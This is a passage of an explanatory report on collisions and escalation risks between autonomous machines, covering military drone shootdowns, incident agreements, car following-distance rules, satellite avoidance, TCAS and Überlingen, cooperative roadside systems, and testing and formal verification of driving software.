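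None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike on Katunia, but all three other teams did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts and shows of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one team agreed. Players on the drone teams joked about the loss, while an officer on one of the other teams announced that "the gloves are off".

Seven teams are very few, but the result is unlikely to be chance. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the three could fall among the seven in

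7! / (3! × 4!) = 35

equally likely ways. Only one of these puts all three in the group with the crewed aircraft, a chance of about 3%. A separate survey of 158 US military officers pointed the same way. The officers chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot of the crewed aircraft survived.

The experiment is limited as evidence about accidents between autonomous machines because the shootdown was deliberate and people flew the drone by remote control. No team played Katunia, so the experiment could not show whether a mild response would invite another attack or a strong one would bring retaliation. All the officers surveyed were American, and civilian leaders, who often make the final decision, may care more about public opinion than officers do.

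Lin-Greenberg also found, in another wargame, that leaders who expect little retaliation may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. This matters because the overall risk depends on two things:

risk of fighting = number of losses × chance that each loss leads to fighting

If losing a drone is a fifth as likely to lead to fighting as losing a crewed aircraft, but drones are lost six times as often, the total risk of fighting is 20% higher with drones. In the RAND game, attacks on uncrewed targets led step by step to an attack on a crewed one.

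Russia's reactions to two shootdowns in 2015 fit the experiment. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia took no visible action. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The comparison is less controlled than the wargames, because Russia may have been less patient after losing the drone.

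### Iran in 2019 and the Black Sea in 2023

On June 20, 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. Relations were already tense after the United States left the agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the shootdown did not start a wider war because the drone had no crew. President Trump lent some support to this view when he said, "We had nobody in the drone," and that a crew would have made a big difference. The United States responded with a cyberattack.

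In the same case, the loss of a machine nearly led to human deaths. Trump wrote the next day that he had called off strikes on three Iranian sites ten minutes before they were due, after a general told him to expect 150 deaths. He said this would have been out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. His advisers had evidently thought a lethal response worth preparing. Escalation was avoided because a person had time to ask about casualties, which an automatic response would not have allowed.

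In the second case, on March 14, 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters harassed a US MQ-9 Reaper drone in international airspace over the Black Sea. The United States said that one of the fighters struck the drone's propeller. The drone's remote operators had to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact. The harassment was deliberate, but the collision may not have been, since it also endangered the Russian pilot.

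The two governments disagreed about the most basic fact of the incident, as the escalation argument predicts. But the United States released the drone's video, the two defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day, and neither side fired. Nobody had died in the incident, and no automatic system took part in the response.

No armed conflict is known to have begun with an accident between autonomous machines. Shugart notes that few major wars have grown out of accidental encounters between ships or aircraft, although there have been close calls. Even a fatal collision between crewed aircraft can end without fighting. In 2001 a Chinese fighter pilot died after hitting a US surveillance plane. The US plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, and China detained its crew but later released them.

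This history is reassuring about how governments behave when they have time to think, but it is weaker evidence about faster machines. None of the four losses of uncrewed machines described here, in 2015, 2016, 2019 and 2023, led to war. If each had a chance c of doing so, the chance that none did would be (1 − c)⁴, which is still about 5% when c is 53%. Four peaceful outcomes therefore rule out only a very high risk. Governments have lost many other drones without going to war, so the true risk must be far lower, but people generally chose the response in those cases too.

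The argument therefore applies best to a narrower set of cases than its usual wording suggests. If two uncrewed drones collide in calm times, the likely result is a diplomatic protest. The danger is much greater if an accident happens during a crisis, near crewed ships whose defences are set to automatic and whose commanders expect to lose if they fire second.

### Agreements on incidents

States dealt with a similar problem during the Cold War, when American and Soviet warships and aircraft repeatedly harassed and sometimes hit each other. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the two governments promised to keep their ships clear of each other, not to simulate attacks, to signal their intentions and to meet every year to discuss incidents. Shugart judges that the agreement made collisions and near-collisions fewer and less severe but did not end them. Soviet warships still deliberately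 pushed against American ones in the 1980s.

The agreement assumes that each vessel has a captain who can understand a signal and exercise judgement. Some later rules require precautions that an uncrewed boat can't take, such as keeping a lookout on duty, and others cover only craft with crews, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*.

Horowitz and Scharre have proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Shugart's more detailed proposals would extend existing agreements between the United States and China to uncrewed craft. They include standard signals, areas closed to armed uncrewed craft, a ban on putting nuclear weapons aboard them, and a way for a state to announce that it has lost control of a machine.

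If a state loses control of a military machine, it can announce this so that a rival is less likely to mistake an accident for a deliberate attack. However, a state could make the same announcement after an attack it ordered. Sharing the machine's logs would make the claim more believable, but few armed forces would accept revealing how the machine detects and selects targets. A warning sent before any harm occurs is more convincing than an explanation afterwards, though a machine with a broken radio may not be able to send one.

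Agreements also do little against a state that intends to cause trouble. Shugart thinks such rules probably wouldn't have prevented the Black Sea collision, because Russia chose to harass the drone. A broken agreement can make matters worse if the other side uses the violation to justify retaliation. India and China had several agreements to keep their border calm, but their troops still fought in 2020. The agreements may have saved lives, though, since limits on weapons near the border led the soldiers to use fists and clubs instead of guns.

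Shugart tested his proposals in a tabletop exercise with the Hoover Institution, set in a future crisis in the South China Sea. The participating experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused. He argues that the United States and its allies would give up little, because they would probably program their machines to follow such rules anyway, and that predictable behaviour by even one side reduces confusion.

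The simple model of machines returning fire supports this view. The chain continues only while each automatic reply triggers another, so it ends if either side's machines stop. A state could, for example, let its machines shoot down incoming missiles automatically but require a person to approve any attack on the ship or aircraft that launched them. This would act somewhat like the exchange's five-second pause, but would not need the rival's consent. However, the launcher may fire again while the person decides. A government that believes the first salvo will settle the battle may not accept that risk, so states are least likely to keep the rule in the crises where it would help most.

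The 1972 agreement renews itself every three years unless one side gives notice. Neither government is publicly known to have done so, so its latest term presumably began in May 2026. No states are publicly known to have signed an autonomous incidents agreement by late 2026, and some are still working out how their own rules apply. In September 2026, Britain's Ministry of Defence was still defining how to regulate and classify the Royal Navy's uncrewed surface vessels, according to *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress* (Allison, 2026).

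## Separation distances, right of way and communication

The Incidents at Sea Agreement depends on captains to keep their distance, know who should give way and signal what they intend to do. Engineers have written versions of all three rules into software, where each has to be exact.

### A safe following distance

A car that follows another needs less clear road than one approaching a wall, because the car in front also covers some distance while it stops. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, worked out how much is enough. All three were at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and they called their set of rules Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The smallest safe gap between the two bumpers is

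d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero if this comes out negative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 15 m/s |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 15 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | Hardest acceleration of the rear car during its response time | 3 m/s² |
| b_min | Gentlest braking the rear car may use after that | 4 m/s² |
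| b_max | Hardest braking expected of the front car | 8 m/s² |

In the worst case, the rear car is speeding up when the front car brakes. It covers 7.9 m in its response time and reaches 16.5 m/s, then needs another 34.0 m to stop, so it travels 41.9 m in all. The front car stops in 14.1 m. The gap must therefore be at least 27.8 m.

That figure is cautious, because 7.5 m would be enough if the rear car held its speed during the response time and then braked as hard as the front car. The extra 20 m reduces road capacity. With cars 5 m long, a lane at this speed carries about 1,640 cars an hour at the longer gap and 4,320 at the shorter one.

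A short proof shows that the rear car never hits the front one. Whenever the gap falls below d, the rear car must respond within the time ρ and then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula allows enough room for that response, so the cars can't touch during it, and the same argument applies each time the gap closes. Thusitha Parakrama of Mobis Parts Europe found a small error in the original derivation, which Braun (2018) corrected in *Minimum safe distance*. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later gave formal proofs for cars travelling in the same direction and in opposite directions.

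The guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max. The table's figures all use a gap of 27.8 m and a rear car that behaves as badly as the rules allow.

| What the front car does | Gap needed | Speed at which the rear car hits it |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 8 m/s² | 27.8 m | No contact |
| Brakes at 10 m/s² | 30.7 m | 4.7 m/s |
| Stops dead, for example against a lorry | 41.9 m | 10.6 m/s |

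A rear car that held its speed and then braked at 8 m/s² would stop within 21.6 m and avoid contact in all three cases. The margin is often enough to prevent a collision even when an assumption is wrong, but this isn't guaranteed.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the rear car cannot determine how hard the car ahead can brake. A high value for b_max covers more cases but makes driving very defensive, and an infinite value would mean treating every car ahead as if it were standing still. The researchers want regulators to set the values. The front car could also send its braking limit by radio. If that limit were 6 m/s², the gap in the example could shrink to 23.2 m.

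For two cars meeting head-on, the RSS safe distance is the sum of their stopping distances, which is 84 m with the same values. This fixes the problem in the earlier example of the bend, where each car left room only for its own stop. But the cars still need to detect each other while they are 84 m apart. If the bend hides them until they are 40 m apart, each has to approach it at no more than about 9.4 m/s. RSS has a separate rule about taking care where visibility is poor.

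The formula also needs correct inputs. If the front car is doing 10 m/s but the tracking software estimates its speed at 15 m/s, the planner will keep a gap of 27.8 m instead of the 35.7 m it needs. No distance rule can prevent every collision, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from steering into it. RSS is therefore designed only to keep a car from causing an accident.

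### Deciding which satellite moves

Satellites can't use following distances, since they can't stop. At an altitude of 550 km a satellite travels at about 7.6 km/s, and two satellites whose paths cross typically pass at about 10 km/s relative to each other. To avoid a collision, an operator has to change one satellite's orbit slightly, hours ahead. A small push Δv along the direction of travel shifts the satellite along its orbit by roughly

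shift ≈ 3 · Δv · t

after a time t of at least an orbit or so. A push of 1 cm/s moves it about 1.3 km in 12 hours, but only about 430 m in four.

If both operators move their satellites to avoid a collision, the maneuvers can cancel out. For example, if two satellites are due at the crossing point at the same instant and each operator delays its own by a tenth of a second, they will still arrive at the same time.

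Under a 2021 agreement between NASA and SpaceX, a Starlink satellite moves to avoid a NASA spacecraft, which holds its course unless SpaceX tells NASA otherwise. Starlink, run by SpaceX, is the largest fleet of satellites, and they can plan and make avoidance manoeuvres without a person. The agreement sets a give-way rule, like the one in the earlier model of two cars at a gap.

The weakness of such a rule is that if the Starlink satellite fails to move and SpaceX doesn't notice in time, the other satellite won't move either, because it is holding its course on purpose. Satellites do fail without warning. Starlink 34343 broke apart in March 2026, according to Stuff (2026). A dead satellite can't give way at all, so only the working Iridium 33 could have moved to avoid its 2009 collision with the defunct Cosmos 2251.

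SpaceX (2026) described a better arrangement in a report to the US communications regulator, the FCC. When another company's satellite passes through Starlink's orbits, that company is usually responsible for avoiding a collision while the encounter is still far off, and SpaceX takes over as the encounter gets close. Only one side acts at a time, but each has a chance to act. If each independently fails to act once in 100 encounters, both fail only once in 10,000.

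In practice, Starlink satellites make nearly all the avoidance manoeuvres. SpaceX counted 207,152 in the six months to the end of May 2026. Outside agreements of the kind just described, other operators' satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times. Pultarova (2026), in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, puts the total for a year at over 355,000.

Most of those manoeuvres were precautions. SpaceX moves a satellite when the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, whereas the usual industry threshold is 1 in 10,000. If each of the 207,152 encounters had carried exactly the threshold risk, ignoring them all would have led to about 0.06 collisions. The real figure is probably higher, because some encounters were much riskier than that. The number of manoeuvres is still a poor measure of how many collisions SpaceX prevented, and it has grown partly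 because SpaceX lowered its threshold.

### Disputes and near misses in orbit

In September 2019, before any of these agreements, the European Space Agency (ESA) moved its Aeolus satellite out of the way of a Starlink satellite after communication with SpaceX had broken down. A bug in SpaceX's alert system had kept its staff from seeing that the risk had risen, according to *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele, Heiland and colleagues, 2025).

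SpaceX had a second dispute in spring 2021, with OneWeb, a competing satellite internet company. OneWeb said the US Space Force had warned of a 1.3% chance that a newly launched OneWeb satellite would hit a Starlink satellite, with a predicted miss distance of about 58 m. OneWeb also said SpaceX switched off the Starlink satellite's automatic avoidance so that OneWeb could steer around it.

SpaceX told the FCC there had been no near miss. It said that the risk had never reached the threshold for a manoeuvre, that the satellites would have missed each other anyway and that the two teams had coordinated successfully. SpaceNews reported that, by September, a SpaceX engineer was describing a "great working relationship" with OneWeb.

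A risk of 1.3% is far above any operator's threshold for manoeuvring, so the companies must have been relying on different estimates. Both estimates could have been made in good faith, because the calculated risk usually drops as new tracking data narrow down where the satellites will be. An automatic system that works well against debris can get in the way when the other object is a satellite whose operator is also trying to avoid a collision. If OneWeb is right about the switch-off, its engineers could plan a safe manoeuvre only once they knew that the other satellite's software would not move it.

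In December 2025, a Chinese satellite launched a few days earlier passed within about 200 m of a Starlink satellite, according to Gizmodo's *New ‘CRASH Clock’ Warns of 2.8-Day Window Before Likely Orbital Collision*. At 10 km/s, a satellite covers that distance in a fiftieth of a second. Michael Nicolls, who runs Starlink's engineering, said that as far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with operators already in orbit. CAS Space, the launch company, replied that it had screened the launch for collisions and that the approach came nearly 48 hours after the satellites had left the rocket.

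Both statements can be true, because responsibility is unclear in that period. SpaceX describes a gap of a day to several weeks between the end of the required launch screening and the point when the US military catalogues the new satellites and begins to screen them. During that gap, often only the owners could tell others where the satellites are.

A satellite that has been in orbit for years can also manoeuvre unexpectedly. SpaceX's *Stargaze* page describes an encounter in late 2025 between a Starlink satellite and one whose operator was not sharing its flight path. The two were due to pass about 9,000 m apart, but five hours beforehand the other satellite manoeuvred, reducing the expected distance to about 60 m. Cameras that Starlink satellites carry for navigation detected the change, and the Starlink satellite planned an avoidance manoeuvre within an hour. SpaceX argues that the response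 might have come too late if a person had had to approve it. The company was promoting its own tracking service, and outsiders can't check the details because it didn't name the other operator.

Most of what is known about how often such surprises happen also comes from SpaceX. WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026) reported that the company counted about 164,000 close approaches over six months that occurred within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre. Starlink had encountered about 650 other manoeuvring satellites in 2026, and only about half of their operators shared flight paths.

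Shared data can also be wrong. SpaceX complains that some predicted paths take a satellite in a stable orbit down into the atmosphere, and that some operators claim their predictions are far more precise than they are. A prediction with an understated error may be worse than none, because it can make a dangerous pass look safe.

### What if the manoeuvres stopped?

All of this depends on satellites continuing to dodge. A shared fault, such as a bad software update, could stop them, and a solar storm could make their positions too uncertain for dodging to work. Thiele and colleagues devised the CRASH Clock to measure how long it would take, on average, for two catalogued objects to pass close enough to risk colliding if no satellite could manoeuvre or control which way it faces.

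The calculation treats satellites like molecules in a gas. In a shell of space with volume V, containing n satellites per cubic kilometre, the rate of dangerous encounters is

rate = ½ · n² · A · v · V

where v is the typical relative speed and A is the area of the circle around one satellite that the other must not enter. For the crowded shell near 550 km, n is about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per km³, v is 10 km/s and V is about 1.8 × 10¹⁰ km³. An approach within 10 m counts as dangerous, so A is about 300 m², or 0.0003 km². The result is about 0.09 encounters a day, or one every 11 days, in that shell alone. Because n appears squared, doubling the number of satellites quadruples the rate.

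Adding the other altitudes, debris and old rocket stages gives the clock's value, τ. The chance of at least one dangerous encounter within time t is 1 − e^(−t/τ). Most values in the table come from the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* page, and the last comes from the paper.

| Date | Clock | Chance within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 164 days | 0.6% |
| January 2021 | 62 days | 1.6% |
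| January 2023 | 11 days | 9% |
| June 2025 | 5.5 days | 17% |
| March 2026 | 3.0 days | 28% |
| May 2026 | 2.5 days | 33% |

News reports from December 2025 give different figures, 121 days for 2018 and 2.8 days for June 2025, which come from the paper's first version. The researchers revised the paper after comments from others in the field, roughly doubling the 2025 figure. By May 2026, however, the clock had fallen below 2.8 days.

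The exact value depends on what counts as dangerous. Satellites that pass within 10 m may well miss each other, although a Starlink satellite with its solar panels out is about 29 m long. Lowering the threshold from 10 m to 4.8 m raises the figure for 2025 from 5.5 days to 23, and the one for 2018 from 164 days to 701. By the same ratio, the figure for May 2026 would be about 10 days. The trend is much more reliable than any single value, because the time shrank by a factor of about 30 between 2018 and 2025 under either definition.

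The formula treats satellites as if they moved at random like molecules, but operators arrange their fleets so that the members stay out of each other's way. To test whether this matters, the researchers simulated the real orbits. The number of approaches within 1 km and within 100 m agreed with the formula to within a factor of two. The simulation started the satellites in their planned positions and left out air drag, which would gradually scatter them.

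The clock shows how quickly operators would have to recover. It doesn't forecast a collision, because satellites are still manoeuvring. In the solar storm of May 2024, nearly half of all active satellites in low orbit manoeuvred within three days, and position errors in such conditions can reach several kilometres. Starlink's 12-hour lead time doesn't help much if operators can't predict where the other satellite will be.

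### How aircraft agree on opposite manoeuvres

Airliners have used automatic messages to avoid each other since the 1980s. They have pilots, so they aren't autonomous machines, but their collision avoidance system, TCAS, chooses a manoeuvre without human input and coordinates it with the other aircraft by radio.

TCAS sends a radio query about once a second, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply with their altitude. The delay before each reply gives the distance. TCAS divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time left, and warns the crew when that time gets short. If the danger persists, it orders the crew to climb or descend, usually 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point.

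The first aircraft to choose also sends the other a message that rules out the same choice. If its own order is to climb, the other may only descend. If both choose "climb" before either message arrives, the aircraft whose transponder has the higher identification number reverses its choice. No two aircraft have the same number, so this always breaks the tie. Two identical driverless cars at a gap have no such built-in difference.

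On July 1, 2002, the method failed over Überlingen in southern Germany. A Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL cargo Boeing were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. The only controller on duty in Zurich was handling two workstations while technicians worked on the radar and telephone systems. The controller noticed the danger late and did not tell the Tupolev to descend until 43 seconds before the collision.

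Seven seconds later, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend, and they continued when the controller again told them to descend. The controller did not know what TCAS had ordered, because its orders went only to the aircraft. The jets collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people aboard, many of them children.

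TCAS is designed for pilots who respond within five seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute. The collision happened 36 seconds after its order, which was enough time for each aircraft to climb or descend about 775 feet. The table shows how far apart they would have been if the Boeing had descended at that rate.

| What the Tupolev does | Vertical distance at the crossing point |
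|---|---|
| Climbs, as TCAS ordered | 1,550 feet (470 m) |
| Stays level | 775 feet (240 m) |
| Descends, as the controller ordered | 0 |

Doing nothing would have been safe, and the controller's order would also have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. Each instruction was reasonable on its own, but it was dangerous for the two crews to obey different sources.

The German investigators gave two immediate causes: the controller noticed the problem too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS order. They also blamed the rules, which were incomplete and partly contradictory about what a crew should do when TCAS and a controller gave conflicting instructions. Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided after a similar conflict, and violent manoeuvres had injured about 100 people. After Überlingen, international rules explicitly required pilots to follow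 TCAS even against a controller's instruction. Engineers also improved the software so that it reverses its orders more reliably when one crew doesn't follow them.

An autonomous car could face the same choice between a message from another car, an order from a roadside system and the output of its own planner. Its designers need to decide in advance which takes priority, and every other machine nearby needs to rely on the same ranking.

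### Accepting responsibility by message

Satellite operators have more time than pilots, but they have often used telephone and email to decide which satellite should move, and this can take days. NASA tested a faster method with Starling, a group of four small satellites. SpaceX had set up a screening service, designed with NASA, that takes operators' planned paths and reports any close approach. An operator can then accept responsibility for moving.

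In the test, Starling accepted responsibility for resolving a close approach to a Starlink satellite, then planned and carried out the manoeuvre by itself. Both satellites could move autonomously, and the exchange determined which one would. SpaceX usually takes on that responsibility. NASA describes one resolved encounter, which shows that the method can work but not how often it would fail.

Machines that negotiate right of way by exchanging messages have to cope with lost ones. Suppose car A sends car B "I'll go first, you wait". If A gets no reply, it can't tell whether B missed the message or B's reply got lost. If B does reply, it can't tell whether the reply arrived. Computer scientists showed in the 1970s that no fixed number of further confirmations removes this uncertainty, because the last one can always get lost.

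Designers can still choose what happens when a message is lost. If car A goes only after car B has confirmed that it will wait, and B does wait, a lost message leaves both cars waiting, which blocks the road but doesn't cause a crash. Repeating messages makes this rare. If 30% of messages are lost at random, the chance of losing five copies in a row is about 0.2%. But losses often come in bursts, for instance when a lorry blocks the signal. Waiting also doesn't protect two satellites on course to collide, so they need a default rule for when they haven't reached an agreement in time.

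### Roadside units and CoSafe

The technical standard SAE J3216 sorts communication between vehicles into four classes by how much each vehicle gives up. The right-hand column lists comparable arrangements from aviation and space.

| Class | What the vehicles receive | Comparable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Status-sharing | Each other's position and speed | Aircraft transponders |
| Intent-sharing | Each other's planned path | Starlink's flight paths, which SpaceX publishes hourly |
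| Agreement-seeking | Proposals about who does what | Starling's acceptance of responsibility |
| Prescriptive | Orders from an authorised party | Air traffic control |

Sharing status alone would help in some of the cases described earlier, though it wouldn't settle which machine goes first. Two cars approaching a bend could learn of each other before their sensors had a clear view, and a car creeping at 1.5 m/s could report that it was moving.

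Wang and colleagues' CoSafe system belongs to the prescriptive class. Its roadside unit, a computer with its own sensors at a junction, receives each participating car's position, speed, planned path and processed view of its surroundings. The unit combines these into one picture, predicts all movements over the next three seconds and checks for collisions, missed stop signals, deadlocks and cars that have stalled for no reason.

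To find deadlocks, the unit records which vehicle each stopped vehicle is waiting for and searches for a closed loop. A single car can't easily do this, as the small roundabout showed. The unit then draws up several possible paths for each unsafe car, always including one that brakes, and searches for the combination that avoids every conflict with the lowest total penalty. It stores which car yielded to which, so the order doesn't flip a moment later. Only the unsafe cars receive a new path, while the others keep driving on their own software.

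The researchers tested CoSafe with seven driving systems in a simulator, on 46 routes with two to eight autonomous cars each. Violations across all four hazards fell from 492 to 60, or by 87.8%. Two of the systems, UniAD and VAD, caused 303 of the original 492 violations. Excluding those two, violations still fell by 82%.

Collisions fell by 92% but deadlocks by only 68%, and with VAD, deadlocks rose from one to five. When cars were already too close to pass, CoSafe often made them all stop, because none of its possible paths included reversing. An employee had to perform that manoeuvre by hand in San Francisco in December 2025.

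One experiment compared ways of choosing the new paths. The cars all ran the same driving system, TCP, and the roadside unit identified the same kinds of hazard each time.

| How the unsafe cars get their paths | Collisions | Deadlocks | Stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 21 | 4 | 4 |
| Each car gets the path that looks best for it alone | 82 | 1 | 0 |
| Cars brake for random periods when paths conflict | 26 | 8 | 6 |
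| Cars choose in the order they are due to arrive | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| CoSafe chooses all the paths together | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Correcting each car separately led to almost four times as many collisions as not intervening. This is the clearest experimental evidence so far that safety measures that make sense for each machine on its own can make things worse when machines meet. Random waiting, the standard way to break a tie between identical machines, also did slightly worse than not intervening. A fixed order helped, but much less than planning the paths together.

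CoSafe also worked when the cars on a route ran three different driving systems, reducing violations from 79 to 17. Poor radio links made it less effective, but it still reduced violations. With TCP, CoSafe cut violations from 34 to 3. The number rose to 8 when messages arrived a quarter of a second late, to 12 when they arrived half a second late, and to 8 when 30% of messages were lost.

All of these results come from simulation, and some of the conditions would be hard to reproduce on a street. Every participating car has to share its planned path and obey orders from outside. About one intervention in six was unnecessary, and in real traffic a needless swerve or stop could itself cause a crash. Drivers, cyclists and non-participating cars can't receive orders, so the unit can only plan around them. The unit also introduces a new risk, because a fault in it would affect every car at the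 junction at once. The cars' own safety software would have to be able to reject a dangerous order, and Überlingen showed that designers would need to settle exactly when.

### What robotaxi companies share today

Rival robotaxi companies are not publicly known to share their cars' positions, planned paths or decisions about which car goes first. 快科技 reported that Waymo's, Zoox's and Tesla's cars in Austin did not communicate with one another. No US rule requires cars to share this data. NHTSA proposed in 2017 that new cars be required to broadcast their position and speed to one another, but withdrew the proposal in 2023.

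The companies have reasons not to share data. A planned path reveals something about how the software makes decisions. A car that relies on a competitor's message may crash if the message is wrong, and it's unclear who would then be liable. Sharing only positions and speeds would avoid most of the first problem, since anyone with a sensor can already measure them.

In all seven known contacts between two robotaxis, both cars belonged to the same company, so rivalry between companies doesn't explain the collisions so far. The company could have let its cars exchange any data. A message from the reversing car might have prevented the contact at Phoenix airport in July 2025 if the other car's planner had been built to wait for it.

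## Testing, proof, crash investigation and recall

A company that programs its cars to wait for another car's message must check whether they do so reliably. It can test the cars on the road or in a simulator, prove properties of the software, or install a second program to monitor the first. Each method misses some faults, which are discovered only after release.

### Road miles

Driving a long way without killing anyone is the most direct evidence that a car is safe. If deaths occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of none in m miles is e^(−λm). To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, a company needs a record that would have had only a 5% chance at that rate:

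e^(−λm) = 0.05, so m = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND published this calculation in 2016. Using the US rate for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they got about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A fleet that covers 500,000 miles a day, as in the earlier example, would need 18 months. One death during testing raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

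The target also depends on the roads. Human drivers in the IIHS comparison had about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, twice the rate Kalra and Paddock used, so about 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough on those roads.

Encounters between two driverless cars accumulate much more slowly, because their number grows with the square of the fleet's size. To show that its cars collide with each other in fewer than one in 10 million encounters, a company needs 30 million encounters without a collision. The fleet of 4,000 cars imagined earlier, with 40,000 encounters a day, would take about two years. A fleet of 400 cars in the same area would have a hundredth as many encounters and would take 205 years, although it would need only ten times as long to cover a given number of miles. The larger fleet would meet a competitor's 100 cars in the same city about 2,000 times a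 day and would need 41 years to reach the same confidence about those encounters.

Each software update weakens the evidence from earlier versions. If a company releases a new version every eight weeks and drives 500,000 miles a day, each version covers 28 million miles. Driving that far without a death shows only that the death rate is below about 11 per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate. Earlier miles are still useful evidence, since most of the software stays the same, but they provide no evidence about faults that an update introduces, such as Waymo's school bus fault.

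### Searching for deadlocks in simulation

A simulator can produce awkward encounters that rarely happen on the road. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang et al., 2025) describes a tool that searches for scenes in which several driverless cars deadlock. A scene specifies each car's starting point, destination and departure time.

After running a scene, the tool checks for a closed loop of waiting cars, as CoSafe does. It records car A as waiting for car B if A has stood still for five seconds and the path A was following before it stopped overlaps B's predicted path in space and time.

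If there is no deadlock, the tool scores how close the scene came to one. Lower is closer:

score = ½ · S + ½ · T

S falls as more of the cars' paths cross. T depends on the crossing point where two cars competed most closely. The tool adds the gap between their arrival times at that point to their two speeds, then scales the sum to between 0 and 1. T is therefore lowest when two cars reach the same spot at low speed and at the same time.

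The tool then alters the scene and keeps the new version if its score is lower. It might change the routes so that more of them cross, or change the timing. For example, if A reached the crossing point four seconds after B, the tool starts A two seconds earlier and B two seconds later.

The researchers tested two driving systems in the CARLA simulator, with up to about six cars in a scene. Roach learned to drive by trial and error. OpenCDA follows hand-written rules, and its cars cooperate by exchanging messages. The researchers compared their method with random scenes and with DoppelTest, the older collision-finding tool. Each method ran for two hours on each of four road layouts (a crossroads, a T-junction, a roundabout and a motorway merge). The table shows totals across the four layouts, averaged over five repeats.

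| Driving system | Search method | Deadlocks detected | Confirmed by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | Random | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Roach | DoppelTest | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Roach | STCLocker | 65.4 | 46.4 |
| OpenCDA | Random | 38.0 | 21.8 |
| OpenCDA | DoppelTest | 52.6 | 29.2 |
| OpenCDA | STCLocker | 122.8 | 48.2 |

The confirmed counts are the better measure, because people who watched the recordings confirmed only about half of STCLocker's detections. With Roach, STCLocker found more than eight times as many confirmed deadlocks as the best alternative, but with OpenCDA it found only 65% more. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Roach cooperates better than OpenCDA, since STCLocker detected about half as many deadlocks with Roach. But the confirmed counts for the two are almost equal, so much of that difference may come from false detections.

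OpenCDA's cars could communicate but still got stuck. In one motorway merge, a car slowed down to join a platoon behind another car. The other car slowed down to stay clear of the first, and both stopped.

Timing changes mattered most for finding deadlocks. With Roach, the number detected fell from 65 to 37 when the researchers switched off the timing changes, and to 46 when they switched off the route changes. Deadlocks depend on cars arriving at almost the same time, which helps explain why ordinary test driving produces so few.

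STCLocker searches for conditions that cause deadlocks, so its results can't show how often deadlocks would happen on real streets. The simulator also gave every car perfect information about its surroundings, so perception errors like Skynet's phantom obstacle could not occur.

All the cars in a scene ran the same system, which is the hardest limitation to remove. Wang and colleagues point out that driving systems from different makers are black boxes. A company that wants to simulate a competitor's robotaxi has to build an imitation from recordings of its driving. The imitation may be accurate in common situations, but it can't reproduce a reaction that nobody has recorded, and it goes out of date when the competitor updates its software. Replaying a recording is worse, because the recorded car doesn't respond to the other car.

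Companies could give a neutral laboratory sealed copies of their software to run against each other. With five companies there would be 15 pairings, including each company's software against itself, and the laboratory would have to repeat five of them whenever one company released a new version. No US rule requires such tests.

### What a proof covers

Testing covers a sample of situations, whereas a proof covers every situation within a stated range. The best-known proof about learned models in a collision avoidance system dates from 2017 and concerns ACAS Xu, a system for drones from the family meant to succeed TCAS. Its advice originally came from a table of about two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table. Each network takes the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five options: carry on, turn weakly left, turn strongly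 left, turn weakly right or turn strongly right.

Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University wrote down ten properties that the networks should have and checked them with a program called Reluplex. One property was that the network never advises carrying on if another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex proved this for 42 of the networks and found inputs for which some networks broke other properties.

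The difficulty comes from the networks' basic unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A tiny network shows the problem. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

The goal is to prove that y never exceeds 1. Each term can be as large as 1, so adding their limits shows only that y is at most 2. The proof works if x ≥ 0 and x < 0 are treated separately, because one term is zero in each case. Two units need at most four cases, but each ACAS Xu network has 300 units and so up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex avoided most of them by splitting a unit into cases only when necessary, but some properties still took hours or days.

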